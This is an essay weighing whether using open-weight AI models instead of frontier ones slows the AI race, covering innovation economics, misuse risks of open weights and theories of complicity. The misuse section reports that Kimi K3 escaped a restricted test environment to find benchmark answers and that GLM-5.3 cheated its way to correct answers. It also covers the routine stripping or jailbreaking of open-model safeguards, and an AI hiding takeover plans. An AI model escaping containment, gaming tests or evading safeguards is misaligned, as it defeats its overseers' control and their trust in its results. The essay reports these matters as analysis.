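Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg explained in *General Purpose Technologies* (1995) how demand from one industry can improve a technology for all the others. A general-purpose technology is one that many industries can use, that keeps getting better, and that makes innovation in those industries more productive. Semiconductors are their main example. When chips improve, manufacturers have more reason to design new products around them. Those products increase demand for chips, which gives chipmakers more reason to keep improving them.

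Neither the chipmakers nor their customers receive all the benefits they create for each other. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg therefore conclude that both sides invest less than would be best for society. Someone who thinks frontier AI is dangerous would welcome this underinvestment, and might worry that each new user reduces it.

A simplified version shows how much a user of open models might add. Suppose each firm has built up an amount *T* of software and know-how, and that a model of quality *z* is worth *Tz* to it. A lab collects a share *s* of this value from its customers, and reaching quality *z* costs it *kz*²/2. The lab earns the most profit when

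*z* = *s* × (total *T* of its customers) / *k*.

Quality rises in proportion to what customers have invested. With nine paying firms, each with *T* equal to 1, the total is 9. If a tenth firm also pays, the total rises to 10 and the lab builds a model that is 11% better. If the tenth firm instead uses an open model and the lab sees a 20% chance of winning it over, the total is effectively 9.2 and the model is only 2% better than with nine firms.

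Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory assumes that a single industry supplies the technology, which fits AI imperfectly. A firm that builds software around Alibaba's Qwen increases demand for better models in general, but Alibaba may be the one to supply them. The frontier labs gain only from the part of that demand they can expect to win.

*A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, by Elhanan Helpman and Trajtenberg, adds timing to the theory. Each new generation of a general-purpose technology prompts firms to invest in things that work with it, and economies benefit only once enough of these exist. Until then, output may grow slowly or even fall. By this account, people who use any AI model today are helping to sustain the technology through its unprofitable early years. Their contribution may also last unusually long, because much of the software written for one model will work with its successors.

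### How drug research responds to a larger market

The best-known estimate of how much innovation a larger market brings comes from medicine. In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Acemoglu and Linn used changes in market size caused by the ageing of the American baby boom, because drug companies had no influence over it. Comparing sales with the number of new drugs would not have isolated the effect of market size, since good new drugs also increase sales.

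They sorted drugs into 33 categories and used a household survey to work out what share of its income each age group spent on each category. They kept these shares fixed over time. The potential market for a category was then

the sum, over all age groups, of (share of income spent on the category) × (the group's total income).

Because the shares are fixed, this figure changes only when the size or income of an age group changes. Acemoglu and Linn compared it with US drug approvals between 1970 and 2000. As the baby boomers aged, fewer new drugs appeared in the categories used mostly by the young, and more appeared in those used by the middle-aged.

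When the potential market for a drug category was 1% larger, about 4% more new nongeneric drugs appeared, or 6% more new drugs when generics (copies of drugs whose patents have expired) were included. These effects look implausibly large, but actual spending seems to have risen by about 4% for each 1% increase in the potential market, so a 1% increase in actual spending brought roughly 1% more new drugs.

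*Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2014) found a much weaker response. It used sales from 14 countries, and estimated the effect of market size from changes in national income and in deaths from each group of diseases. In its preferred estimate, a 1% larger market brought 0.23% more new drugs, or one new drug for every $2.5 billion of extra revenue. The paper suggests the response may be weak because a growing market attracts competitors who push down profits, or because companies make the easiest discoveries first. Both seem likely in AI as well.

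These estimates give a rough idea of what switching to open models might do. The Atlanta Fed (2026), a regional branch of the US central bank, estimates that American private firms will spend about $280 billion on AI in 2026. Suppose 10,000 firms each use open models for work that would cost $1.6 million a year on Claude Fable 5.2. If all that work eventually moved to frontier models at today's prices, it would add $16 billion, or 5.7%, to a market of that size. Under the estimates above, innovation would then rise by 1.3% to 5.7%. If only a tenth of the work moved, innovation would rise by 0.13% to 0.57%. A single firm's work would raise innovation by at most 0.0006%, and most firms spend far less on AI. More than half of those the Atlanta Fed surveyed expected to spend no more than $200 per employee.

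The effect in AI is probably nearer the bottom of these ranges. A patent protects a drug for years, while open models catch up with a frontier model in about four months, so a larger market is worth less to a lab than to a drug company. Acemoglu and Linn conclude that drug research responds to market changes 10 to 20 years ahead because drugs take so long to develop. Labs, by contrast, replace their best models within months, so they gain little by training a model today for firms that might upgrade in 2030. But they might order data centres with those firms in mind, since such contracts run for years.

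The study also compares categories of drugs with each other, so some of the effect may come from companies moving researchers between diseases without increasing research overall. That would be encouraging for anyone who wants buyers to leave the frontier, because it suggests that research can shift to cheaper models when buyers do.

### When a cheaper model is good enough

Buyers who are content with the quality of existing models mostly want to pay less. This gives labs a reason to build cheaper models, but a much weaker reason to build more capable ones.

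Most AI use in 2025 did not involve the most capable models. Demirer and colleagues ranked tokens by the capability of the model that processed them, and found that even the token at the 90th percentile came from a model well below the best available. Programmers used models close to the frontier, while people who wanted translation or role-play used much weaker ones. Labs seeking revenue will pay most attention to programmers and others with hard tasks, since closed models earned about 96% of OpenRouter's revenue in mid-2025. A person who translates letters with a small open model has almost no influence on what those labs build next.

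But what counts as good enough keeps rising, as it did throughout 2025. A passage quoted in *LLMs werden radikal billiger* compares this to personal computers and smartphones, which became only slightly cheaper while their abilities grew enormously. Few people who were satisfied with their computer in 1995 would have accepted the same machine in 2005. Still, a firm can usually get this year's best abilities from an open model next year, so rising standards help frontier labs only when customers can't or won't wait.

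Demand for cheap AI might also help the frontier indirectly, because methods that make small models more efficient often work on large ones. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) presents an economic model in which greater efficiency raises both total computing use and industry revenue, because developers respond by building systems that need far more computing. That result follows from the model's assumptions, and the measured effects are smaller. Even with Demirer and colleagues' elasticity of 1.1, halving prices would raise total spending by only 7% while more than doubling the number of tokens used, so cheap AI probably increases demand for chips more than it increases revenue.

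### Chips that labs can't use

While chips and electricity are scarce, a server that runs a small model can't help train a large one. On this view, demand for cheap AI slows the frontier labs by competing with them for hardware.

How much it slows them depends on how quickly manufacturers can respond. Suppose that when the price of chips rises by 1%, existing customers buy *d*% fewer and manufacturers make *e*% more. Each extra chip that someone orders then takes

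*d* / (*d* + *e*)

chips away from other customers. If factories are already working at full capacity, *e* is zero and every extra order displaces another one. If *d* is 1 and *e* is 3, it displaces only a quarter of a chip, and manufacturers make the other three quarters.

Computing was scarce in early autumn 2026. Scott (2026) reported in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* that the cloud company Nebius would charge 17% to 21% more to rent four kinds of Nvidia chip from 1 October. Frontier labs get most of their computing through long contracts, so rising rents mainly hurt smaller customers. But Anthropic also buys some at short notice, and if its suppliers raised their prices as much as Nebius did, the same money would buy 15% to 17% less computing.

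The shortage may already be easing. Around the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. Renting an otherwise idle server doesn't deprive a lab of hardware, and it helps the owner pay for more chips. Even during a shortage, high prices encourage manufacturers to build more factories, which eventually makes chips cheaper for everyone. Competing with labs for hardware can therefore delay them for months, but it is a poor way to hold them back for years.

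### A bank decides whether to upgrade

MIT FutureTech uses the example of a bank that replaces customer service staff with a chatbot. The bank first has to train a model on its own data and arrange computing power. Invented numbers show how these upfront costs affect a later decision to buy from a frontier lab.

Suppose the bank gets 200,000 enquiries a year, and each one costs $6 when a person answers it. The managers don't want to fund frontier labs, so they spend $1 million setting up a chatbot with an open-weight model. The chatbot settles half the enquiries, saving $600,000 a year. If each enquiry takes 5,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, at $1 and $4 per million, the model costs only $1,800 a year to use.

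New managers with no objection to frontier labs then take over. Fable 5.2 would settle 58% of the enquiries and cost $16,000 a year. The 16,000 extra enquiries it settles would save $96,000, or $81,800 after subtracting the model's higher price. The bank could keep its organised records and its connections to other software, but it couldn't use its adapted weights with Claude. Testing the new model and writing new instructions for it would cost $50,000.

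The bank could also wait for an open model that is as good as Fable 5.2. The table assumes that such a model would cost as little to use as the current one and that switching to it would also cost $50,000.

| Choice | Gain over two years compared with keeping the current model |
|---|---|
| Move to Fable 5.2 now | $113,600 |
| Wait 4 months for an equally good open model | $110,000 |
| Wait 8 months for an equally good open model | $78,000 |

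With a four-month wait, the choices are almost equal, so even a mild preference for avoiding the labs would be enough to decide between them. With an eight-month wait, which is more realistic for unusual tasks, Fable 5.2 is clearly better. The price of the models matters little here, because both cost far less than the staff.

If the current open model already settled 56% of enquiries, Fable 5.2 would bring in only $19,600 over two years, before subtracting the cost of switching. The bank would then keep the open model.

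### Using no AI at all

Someone who finds the reply convincing might decide to use no AI. The table compares this with using an open-weight or small model.

| Mechanism | Using an open-weight or small model | Using no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper or better chips | Adds a little, or almost nothing on a computer the buyer already owns | Adds nothing |
| Work reorganised around AI | Adds to frontier sales if the buyer later upgrades | Adds nothing |
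| Skills and software that work with any model | Adds something, even if the buyer never upgrades | Adds nothing |
| Persuading investors and other firms | Adds little, or almost nothing if the use is private | Adds nothing |

A person who quietly runs a small model on an old laptop has almost no effect on demand for chips or on other people's opinions. They would have to use no AI at all to fully avoid building up habits, skills and software that could later work with a frontier model. But abstaining means giving up the useful work a cheap model could do, and it brings no customers to the companies that compete with frontier labs on price.

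Avoiding AI altogether may not make a later frontier purchase less likely. If the bank had kept its human staff instead of using an open model, the new managers could have bought Fable 5.2 as their first AI system. Setup would have cost $1 million, but the bank would have saved $680,000 a year after paying for the model, a gain of $360,000 over two years. Using the open model first cut the cost of moving to Claude from $1 million to $50,000, but it also cut the yearly benefit from $680,000 to $81,800. If open models keep improving, a bank that already uses one may never have a good reason to pay Anthropic, while a bank that waited still has most of its savings to gain.

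## Does choosing open-weight models support other dangers?

A bank that runs an open-weight model avoids paying Anthropic, but some of the people who most fear the frontier race also fear open weights, because criminals can download the same model as the bank. They could use it to break into computers, and they could use open-weight models to help make biological weapons if the models get good enough.

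### Why a release is permanent

Anthropic screens requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or weapons work and can shut down a customer's account, as Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) explains. A lab can also withdraw a closed model, as US export controls temporarily forced Anthropic to do with Fable 5 in June 2026. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once copies are on private computers around the world. A bill introduced in Congress that summer would require large AI companies to be able to shut their models down, but Mowshowitz notes in *AI #179 Part 2* that it leaves out open-weight models, which can't have a kill switch.

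*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues) described the problem in 2023, when open models were far weaker than they are now. Anyone who has the weights can get around the developer's safeguards, and people with enough skill and computing power can train the model to do harmful things it couldn't do before. If the developer finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it, and criminals have a reason to keep the old one. The paper concluded that developers should not publish the weights of some highly capable models, at least at first.

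Removing safeguards has since become common. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel count thousands of model versions on Hugging Face from which people have stripped every safeguard. Hundreds of these are versions of gpt-oss, which OpenAI had delayed releasing so it could do extra safety testing. Vonk (2026), who usually argues in favour of running models at home, puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026, at about $1,200 in *Open weights, no brakes*.

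### What recent tests found

The best evidence concerns hacking. In July 2026 two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights. They used a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to take over. On average, K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for the older GLM-5.2. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended organisations when someone directs it and first gets it into the network.

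K3 also failed to build a complete attack on any of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced four weeks after K3, did much better. Vonk reports that in Anthropic's tests on the same benchmark, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be luck. Anthropic had decided in April that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them in an update.

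The six-to-seven-month lag in hacking that Barry found may matter less to criminals. AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, which ordinary customers can't do. A criminal might therefore get more help from a weaker open model than from a stronger closed one that blocks the request.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The study comes from Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but government testers found similar weaknesses in other open models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro refused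 only occasionally, and that testers easily got around the refusals. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) was slightly less critical, calling that model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed".

These weaknesses have not yet led to a known disaster. Blanco (2026), citing Nathan Lambert, reports in *GLM-5.3* that by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly blamed the model for a serious attack. This is only mildly reassuring, because a month is a short time and attackers rarely reveal which model they used.

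Evidence about biology is more limited, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests. Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others already available. Özcan and colleagues object that each release raises the baseline against which the next is compared. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

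### Moonshot removes hacking data

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful to hackers before publishing its weights in November 2026. The model had become steadily better at hacking during training, though Moonshot had not set out to teach it to hack (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning exercises. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming work.

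Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained with the security data left in, on a test of attacking recently disclosed flaws in real software. The released model solved 81% of the tasks and the other version 90.5%, so removing the data doubled the failure rate but left most of the ability. Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The extra training had therefore added 57 percentage points, and removing the data reduced that gain by about a sixth. Someone with the weights could also try to restore the lost ability by training the model on security data again.

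Moonshot says that open models should not extend what AI can do in hacking, and that K3.1 Pro is weaker than closed models that have been on sale for at least three months. Outsiders can't check the comparison because Moonshot used its own test. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on it, so keeping K3.1 Pro private would have done little to keep hacking capabilities from criminals. But Moonshot's rule also lets open models become more dangerous whenever closed ones do. If developers follow it, slowing the frontier race would also slow the growth of this danger.

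### The case for open weights

Keeping the strongest models closed gives a few companies power over everyone who relies on them. Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that open weights could make the difference between living as "free yeomen" and as "corporate serfs". Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, gives an example of this power in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. In mid-2026 Anthropic had a policy that could silently worsen Claude's answers for users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected, but Konwinski was troubled that the company had assumed the decision was its to make. A developer can't make such a change to a model that users have already downloaded.

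Elizabeth Seger, the lead author of the 2023 paper, has since said the clearest argument for open models is preventing a concentration of power. That view is consistent with wanting to keep the most dangerous models closed. But open weights spread power less than they seem to, because anyone can use Kimi K3 but very few organisations can afford to train its successor. Konwinski doesn't want openness at all costs. He proposes a publicly and charitably funded research commons where scientists could work on frontier models without joining a private lab.

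Independent researchers need access to weights for some kinds of safety research, including part of AISI's work. Konwinski argues that safety depends on many people being able to find mistakes, as it does in medicine and aviation. Mowshowitz replies that a lab can let researchers examine a model's internals without publishing the weights, though this carries some risk of a leak. The lab would also decide which researchers get access.

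Open models can help defenders too. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Closed models refused to help with the defence, so Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2, according to *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI. Fable 5's safeguards also flagged a request from the letter's author for a security scan. The attacking agents came from a closed lab, so keeping weights private doesn't prevent every accident.

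Closed models can also help defenders a great deal. Organisations that Anthropic trusted with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Seger and colleagues expected open release of highly capable models to favour attackers, partly because fixes take time to develop and reach users. Epoch AI's Firefox result supports that expectation.

### Should governments restrict open weights?

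In August 2026, Alexander argued for neutrality, although he doubts that open weights can last. He considers the danger of AI escaping human control separately from that of criminals misusing it.

Nobody yet knows how to make very powerful AI reliably safe, so in his view hobbyists with open models aren't ruining a solution the labs already have. If the labs did find one, he expects their models to be about six months ahead of the open ones. In that time, safe closed models could help warn people and prepare them.

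On misuse, Alexander thinks people resist paying to prevent a disaster but react strongly after one, so campaigners should save their political influence for dangers where acting after the first disaster would be too late. These include an AI takeover, because a clever AI would hide its plans until it was ready to win, but not hacking, because governments would act after the first few very expensive attacks.

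He extends this argument to bioterrorism. The median death toll on Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by people other than governments is zero. AI would make such attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, and he expects even two deaths from an AI-assisted attack to bring a ban. He admits that a smaller attack may not come first, because bioterrorism is so rare and AI is improving so fast.

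The average lag in general ability is closer to four months than six, but the bigger weakness in Alexander's plan is that a ban can't take back a model people have already downloaded. Moonshot's open models went from solving 33% of its hacking test in July to 81% in October. If a government took three months to pass a law after a serious attack, criminals might by then have a much stronger model than the one that caused the attack, and they could keep it permanently.

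Mowshowitz argues for restricting open-weight frontier models. He says they are unsafe and that "nothing can fix this", because users can always remove the safeguards. If such models became dangerous enough, a government might monitor everyone's computer use to try to control them. People would then have less freedom than if the developer had kept the weights private, which is a serious problem for Alexander's argument about yeomen and serfs. Mowshowitz accepts that people can reasonably support open models up to some level of capability. Soon after the July letter in support of open weights, he predicted that open models would probably match Mythos within a year. GLM-5.3 nearly matched it within weeks, according to Anthropic's tests.

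Özcan and colleagues propose standards that get stricter as models become more capable. Developers could still publish most weights, but might have to limit the most dangerous ones to verified users. This seems better than treating all open models alike, since a small model that summarises documents adds almost nothing to what criminals can already do. Governments would have to test models before release, because testing afterwards would be too late.

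### What does one buyer add?

A firm that downloads GLM-5.2 gives criminals nothing new, because the weights are already public. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes a warning from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries to mean that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users. If so, a firm does not protect anyone by refusing to run a model that is already available.

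A buyer can still affect which models developers release next. The expected harm a buyer adds is how much their choice raises the chance of another release, multiplied by the extra harm that release would do beyond what criminals could already do with other models. That extra harm is close to zero for a small model, or for one no more capable than its open rivals. It is much larger for a release like GLM-5.3, which was well ahead of earlier open models in a dangerous ability.

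*p* depends mostly on how much the firm pays the developer. At K3's price of $15 per million output tokens, a firm that uses 20 billion a year would pay Moonshot $300,000 for them. A firm that runs an old Kimi model on its own servers usually pays Moonshot nothing and adds little to the popularity of its newest model.

| Buyer | What the developer gains | Encouragement for the next release |
|---|---|---|
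| Runs an old release privately | Almost nothing | Close to none |
| Runs the newest release privately | A download, and sometimes a licence fee | Small |
| Uses the newest release through an independent host | Visible use, and sometimes a share of the fee | Small to moderate |
| Pays the developer to use the newest release | The whole fee, usage data and evidence of demand | Largest |

Paying a developer helps it build a stronger model, but doesn't guarantee that it will publish the weights. Alibaba, for example, kept the weights of Qwen4-Max private. Using open weights for free may even make publishing less attractive to a developer, if the users would otherwise have paid. But firms that build their products on open weights have a reason to lobby against restrictions on them, and a large firm's lobbying could matter more than its downloads.

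Buyers who pay could favour developers that take precautions. Z.ai announced that it would delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it used the time to evaluate the model with vetted security partners. Since the safeguards still failed most of the time in Anthropic's tests, rewarding such precautions probably achieves little. Someone who worries about both the race and misuse would do better to run an old or small model that is good enough for the job.

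### What a self-hosting firm must do itself

A firm that hosts its own model also has to replace the closed provider's safety work. Employees or customers may misuse the model, and the model may misbehave on its own. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 violated instructions in some tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Constantin reports that Kimi K3 escaped from a restricted test environment in August and found a benchmark's answers online.

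TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* summarises guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre for organisations that use AI agents. It advises them to assign responsibility for several tasks before they connect an agent to real data or infrastructure. Combined with the jobs that closed providers normally do, this means that a self-hosting firm needs:

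- an owner for the system, and someone who approves what it can access
- permissions that cover only what each task requires
- monitoring of what the model does and, if many people can use it, of what they ask it to do
- a way to block dangerous requests and remove a user's access
- someone who reviews incidents and can stop the system immediately
- tests before each change of model, and someone who watches for newly discovered flaws, because the developer can't update the firm's copy

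Paid staff do much of this work, which reduces the savings from self-hosting. An inference provider may do some of it, so a buyer should ask whether the provider screens requests, keeps records and replaces faulty models. How much work is needed also depends on what the model can do. An agent that can change customer records needs constant supervision, while a small offline model that someone uses to summarise their own documents needs almost none of these measures.

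## Is it complicity to use a model without paying its maker?

Someone who uses a small offline model to summarise private documents gives the model's developer almost nothing. People who fear the frontier race may still feel uneasy about doing this, as a vegetarian might about eating a steak that a friend was going to throw away. They could object that the user contributes to a wrong, benefits from it, or appears to approve of it. Philosophers have theories about each of these objections, and the same person can be complicit under one theory but not another.

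Complicity requires someone else to have done wrong. Here the supposed wrong is racing to build frontier models at serious risk to the public. If the risk is small or worth taking, the user has nothing to be complicit in.

### Contributing to a wrong

Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, define complicity as a secondary contribution that affects, or could affect, someone else's wrongdoing. This is less than cooperation, in which everyone involved shares full responsibility, but more than pardoning a wrong that is wholly in the past, which may contribute nothing.

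Lawford-Smith, in *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, applies their theory to people who buy clothes made in sweatshops. How much blame a contributor deserves depends on:

- how bad the wrong is
- how responsible the contributor is, which requires that they act voluntarily and know, or should know, that they are contributing and that the act they contribute to is wrong
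- how much they contribute, which depends on whether the contribution is essential, close to the wrong, repeated or hard to undo, whether they helped to plan the wrong, and whether they and the wrongdoer respond to each other
- how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose

Lawford-Smith thinks many shoppers are complicit, even though few of them approve of sweatshops. She answers the objection that a single purchase makes no difference by pointing out that shops often reorder in batches, so if each purchase has a one in a hundred chance of triggering an order, a shopper can expect to trigger one order for every hundred purchases.

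Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives their theory as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose).

A bank teller who helps a robber at gunpoint has no responsibility, and so no blame. An employee whose boss insists on Claude has a similar but weaker excuse. Suppose each factor is scored from 0 to 1, and someone who knows about the race freely downloads a model. Their responsibility is 1, the badness of the race is 0.8 and their contribution is 0.001. If they dislike the race, their blame is 0.0008. If they mildly hope the developer wins, and so share its purpose to a degree of 0.5, their blame is about 600 times as large. That seems excessive for a hope that changes nothing, so the theory is probably more useful as a checklist of factors than as a way to calculate blame.

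In *Causeless complicity*, Christopher Kutz (2007) argues that people can be accomplices to a crime without making any difference to it. Someone who gives a burglar a spare set of tools is complicit even if the burglar never needs them. In the earlier book that Lawford-Smith discusses, Kutz argues that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally take part in it, whatever difference each of them makes. The airmen who bombed Dresden are an example.

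Lawford-Smith objects that hardly any shoppers intend to take part in exploitation, so this theory excuses nearly all of them. It would also excuse an OpenAI subscriber who hates the race and only wants help with spreadsheets. Lepora and Goodin's theory would not excuse that subscriber, who knows where the money goes. Their theory seems better for purchases, since a lab can spend a customer's $20 whether or not the customer supports the race.

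Kutz also considers approval given after a wrong has been committed. This matters for open-weight models because every download comes after the developer has finished training. His example is the US government lawyers who wrote memos defending abusive interrogations, some of which may already have happened. He thinks approving a past wrong can, in limited circumstances, make someone an accomplice if the wrong is likely to be repeated and the approval makes that more likely. Someone who downloads Kimi without praising it publicly doesn't meet this condition, but a well-known programmer who celebrates each new Kimi release might, though they have far less authority than a government lawyer.

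### Benefiting from a wrong

A downloaded model can benefit someone who had no part in making it. In *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm*, Barry and Wiens ask when innocent people who benefit from a wrong owe something to its victims. In one case, Bill steals John's car and gives it to Susan, who doesn't know it was stolen but still has to give it back. In another, a terrorist's bomb drives two strangers into the same café, where they meet and later build a very profitable business. They have no special duty to the bomb's victims, although they would never have met without the bombing.

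Barry and Wiens say the difference is that Susan sustains the harm to John for as long as she keeps his car. Beneficiaries can sustain a harm by keeping something the victim has a claim to, or its value. They can also sustain it by keeping the rewards of an unfair institution, as men do when their law firm promotes them through a system that holds women back. If someone else fully compensates the victims, the beneficiaries no longer owe them anything.

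By this test, someone who runs a downloaded model owes nothing to the people the AI race endangers. Those people have no claim to the file, and deleting it wouldn't make them safer. If the developer trained the model on a novelist's books without permission, the novelist might have a stronger claim, but that complaint would apply equally to a harmless model.

Barry and Wiens limit their test to people who benefit innocently, and someone who knowingly picks a model that came out of the race may not qualify. Lawford-Smith describes a stricter view from the philosopher Avia Pasternak. On this view, people who seek out a benefit they know to be tainted, or who could avoid it without an unreasonable burden, may owe the victims more than the benefit is worth.

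It is hard to say how much a user would owe. Barry and Wiens adapt a case from Daniel Butt, another philosopher who thinks beneficiaries can have such duties. Your neighbour pays a contractor $2,000 to pave his driveway, but an enemy of his tricks the contractor into paving yours instead. Butt suggests you pay your neighbour whatever you would have been willing to pay for the work. By that measure, someone who would have paid $5 a month for a free model owes $5 a month. But the race endangers almost everyone, including the user, so there is no obvious person to pay. Goodin and Barry, in *Benefiting from the Wrong-doing of Others*, call such questions "far more vexing" when the beneficiary can't just hand something back. A donation to safety research might be the nearest equivalent to repayment.

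Some philosophers explain the duty by arguing that people who keep a benefit undermine their own condemnation of the wrong that produced it. This fits the unease of someone who criticises the labs but uses their inventions every day. Aarhus University's *New research in the Journal of Political Philosophy* reports an objection from Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who argues that the same reasoning would oblige victims to accept any repayment they are offered, which nobody thinks they have to do.

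### Appearing to approve

Driver (2014), in *Featured Philosop-her*, imagines Rebecca, who opposes sweatshops and cares about their workers but buys a sweatshop blouse because she believes, correctly, that the company won't respond to one sale. Driver thinks most people would still find this wrong. Rebecca may be failing to honour the good, which differs from promoting it, and her purchase may dishonour the workers who made the blouse. Driver suggests that people should consider both what they intend by their actions and how others could reasonably interpret them.

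The idea of dishonour fits AI less well than clothing. Somebody has already suffered to make Rebecca's blouse, but the catastrophe people fear from frontier AI hasn't happened. A user might still feel that relying on a lab's model makes light of a danger they claim to take seriously. For someone who campaigns against the labs, this could be a matter of integrity even if nobody else finds out.

If a firm moves from Claude to Qwen without comment, others will assume it wanted to save money, because that is why most firms switch. The firm could turn the move into a protest by explaining its reasons.

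### Discarded meat and used clothes

Philosophers have worked through a very similar problem in the ethics of food. Freegans live as far as possible on what others throw away. Freegan.info's *Freegan Philosophy* describes taking part in the ordinary economy as "a form of complicity" in sweatshops and factory farming. In animal ethics, a freegan diet usually means a vegan diet plus any animal products that would otherwise go to waste.

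*The Freegan Challenge to Veganism* (Milburn and Fischer, 2021) sets out the argument that using a product without paying its maker is innocent, with discarded meat as the example. The usual argument against meat is that it is wrong to support a practice that causes extensive and unnecessary harm, and that people support factory farming by buying its products. Someone who takes a ham sandwich from the bin pays nobody and doesn't cause a farmer to raise another pig, so that argument gives no reason to leave the sandwich there. Peter Singer, a leading defender of animals, and his co-author Jim Mason call freegans "impeccably consequentialist".

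The philosopher Donald Bruckner goes further, arguing that people who accept the usual case for veganism should eat some roadkill, because growing vegetables also kills animals through harvesting machines and pesticides. Similarly, a person who refuses all AI but pays for Microsoft's office software may do more for the labs than someone who runs a free model on an old laptop, because Microsoft owns shares in OpenAI and Anthropic.

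Milburn and Fischer answer several objections that Driver has raised to freeganism. Eating discarded meat may suggest to other people that eating meat is normal. But freegans can eat it in private or explain themselves, and most people who see them won't change their diet. Freegans may also get into the habit of benefiting from other people's misdeeds while doing nothing wrong themselves. Milburn and Fischer reply that vegans do this too when they eat at restaurants that survive by selling meat. Driver's last objection is about character. A freegan who would be disappointed if everyone gave up meat, because the free supply would end, has the wrong attitude to the harm. Milburn and Fischer think freegans can avoid this by sincerely wanting the farms to close.

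Andy Lamey makes an objection closer to Kutz's, that eating farmed meat endorses the slaughter after the fact. In a separate chapter, Milburn considers six criticisms of freeganism, including that promoting it is bad activism, and concludes that freeganism is still defensible in many circumstances.

Buying used goods can increase sales of new ones by raising their resale value. Suppose a new leather jacket costs $200 and its owner can later sell it for $50, making the net cost $150. If shoppers who refuse to buy new leather push the used price up to $60, the net cost falls to $140, and more people will buy new jackets. Kutz describes a more sinister version, in which a burglar decides to rob a house after hearing about someone who can sell the loot.

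This objection doesn't apply to model weights because they have no first owner who hopes to resell them. Copying a file also uses nothing up, so a download doesn't deprive anyone else or cause the developer to make a replacement. In these respects, downloading a model is more innocent than eating from a bin, since someone else might have wanted the food. But downloaders can't claim to be preventing waste, which is one of the better arguments for freeganism.

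Developers also gain more from a download than a farmer gains when someone eats a sandwich from a bin. Alibaba announces its download totals and welcomes the adapters that users build. A downloaded model is therefore more like a free sample, which a shop gives away in the hope of finding customers. Taking a sample is not a serious wrong, and the shop gains little from someone who never buys anything. But the argument that consuming without paying is innocent is weaker when the producer wants people to consume.

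### Four users

Someone who downloads a two-year-old model, runs it on their own computer and tells nobody adds one to a download count that few people still watch. Under Lepora and Goodin's theory, this person is barely complicit, and under Kutz's they aren't complicit at all unless they mean to help the developer win. Nobody can misinterpret their choice, because nobody knows about it. However, they also say nothing against the race. Driver calls such silence "tolerance complicity" when it means putting up with a wrong that one ought to challenge. *Silence as complicity and action as silence* points out that silence is hard to classify as either contributing to a wrong or taking part in it. If the silence is a problem, the person can speak out against the race and still use the model.

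Someone who pays an independent host contributes more, and does so every month. If a firm spends $600,000 a year with a host that has agreed to pass a tenth of it to the model's developer, the developer receives $60,000 a year, as much as 250 people would pay for a $20 monthly subscription. If the licence requires no payment, most of the money stays with the host or goes to chip suppliers, which are further from the wrong. The firm should find out whether its host pays the developer, because under Lepora and Goodin's theory, people are also to blame for contributions they should have known about.

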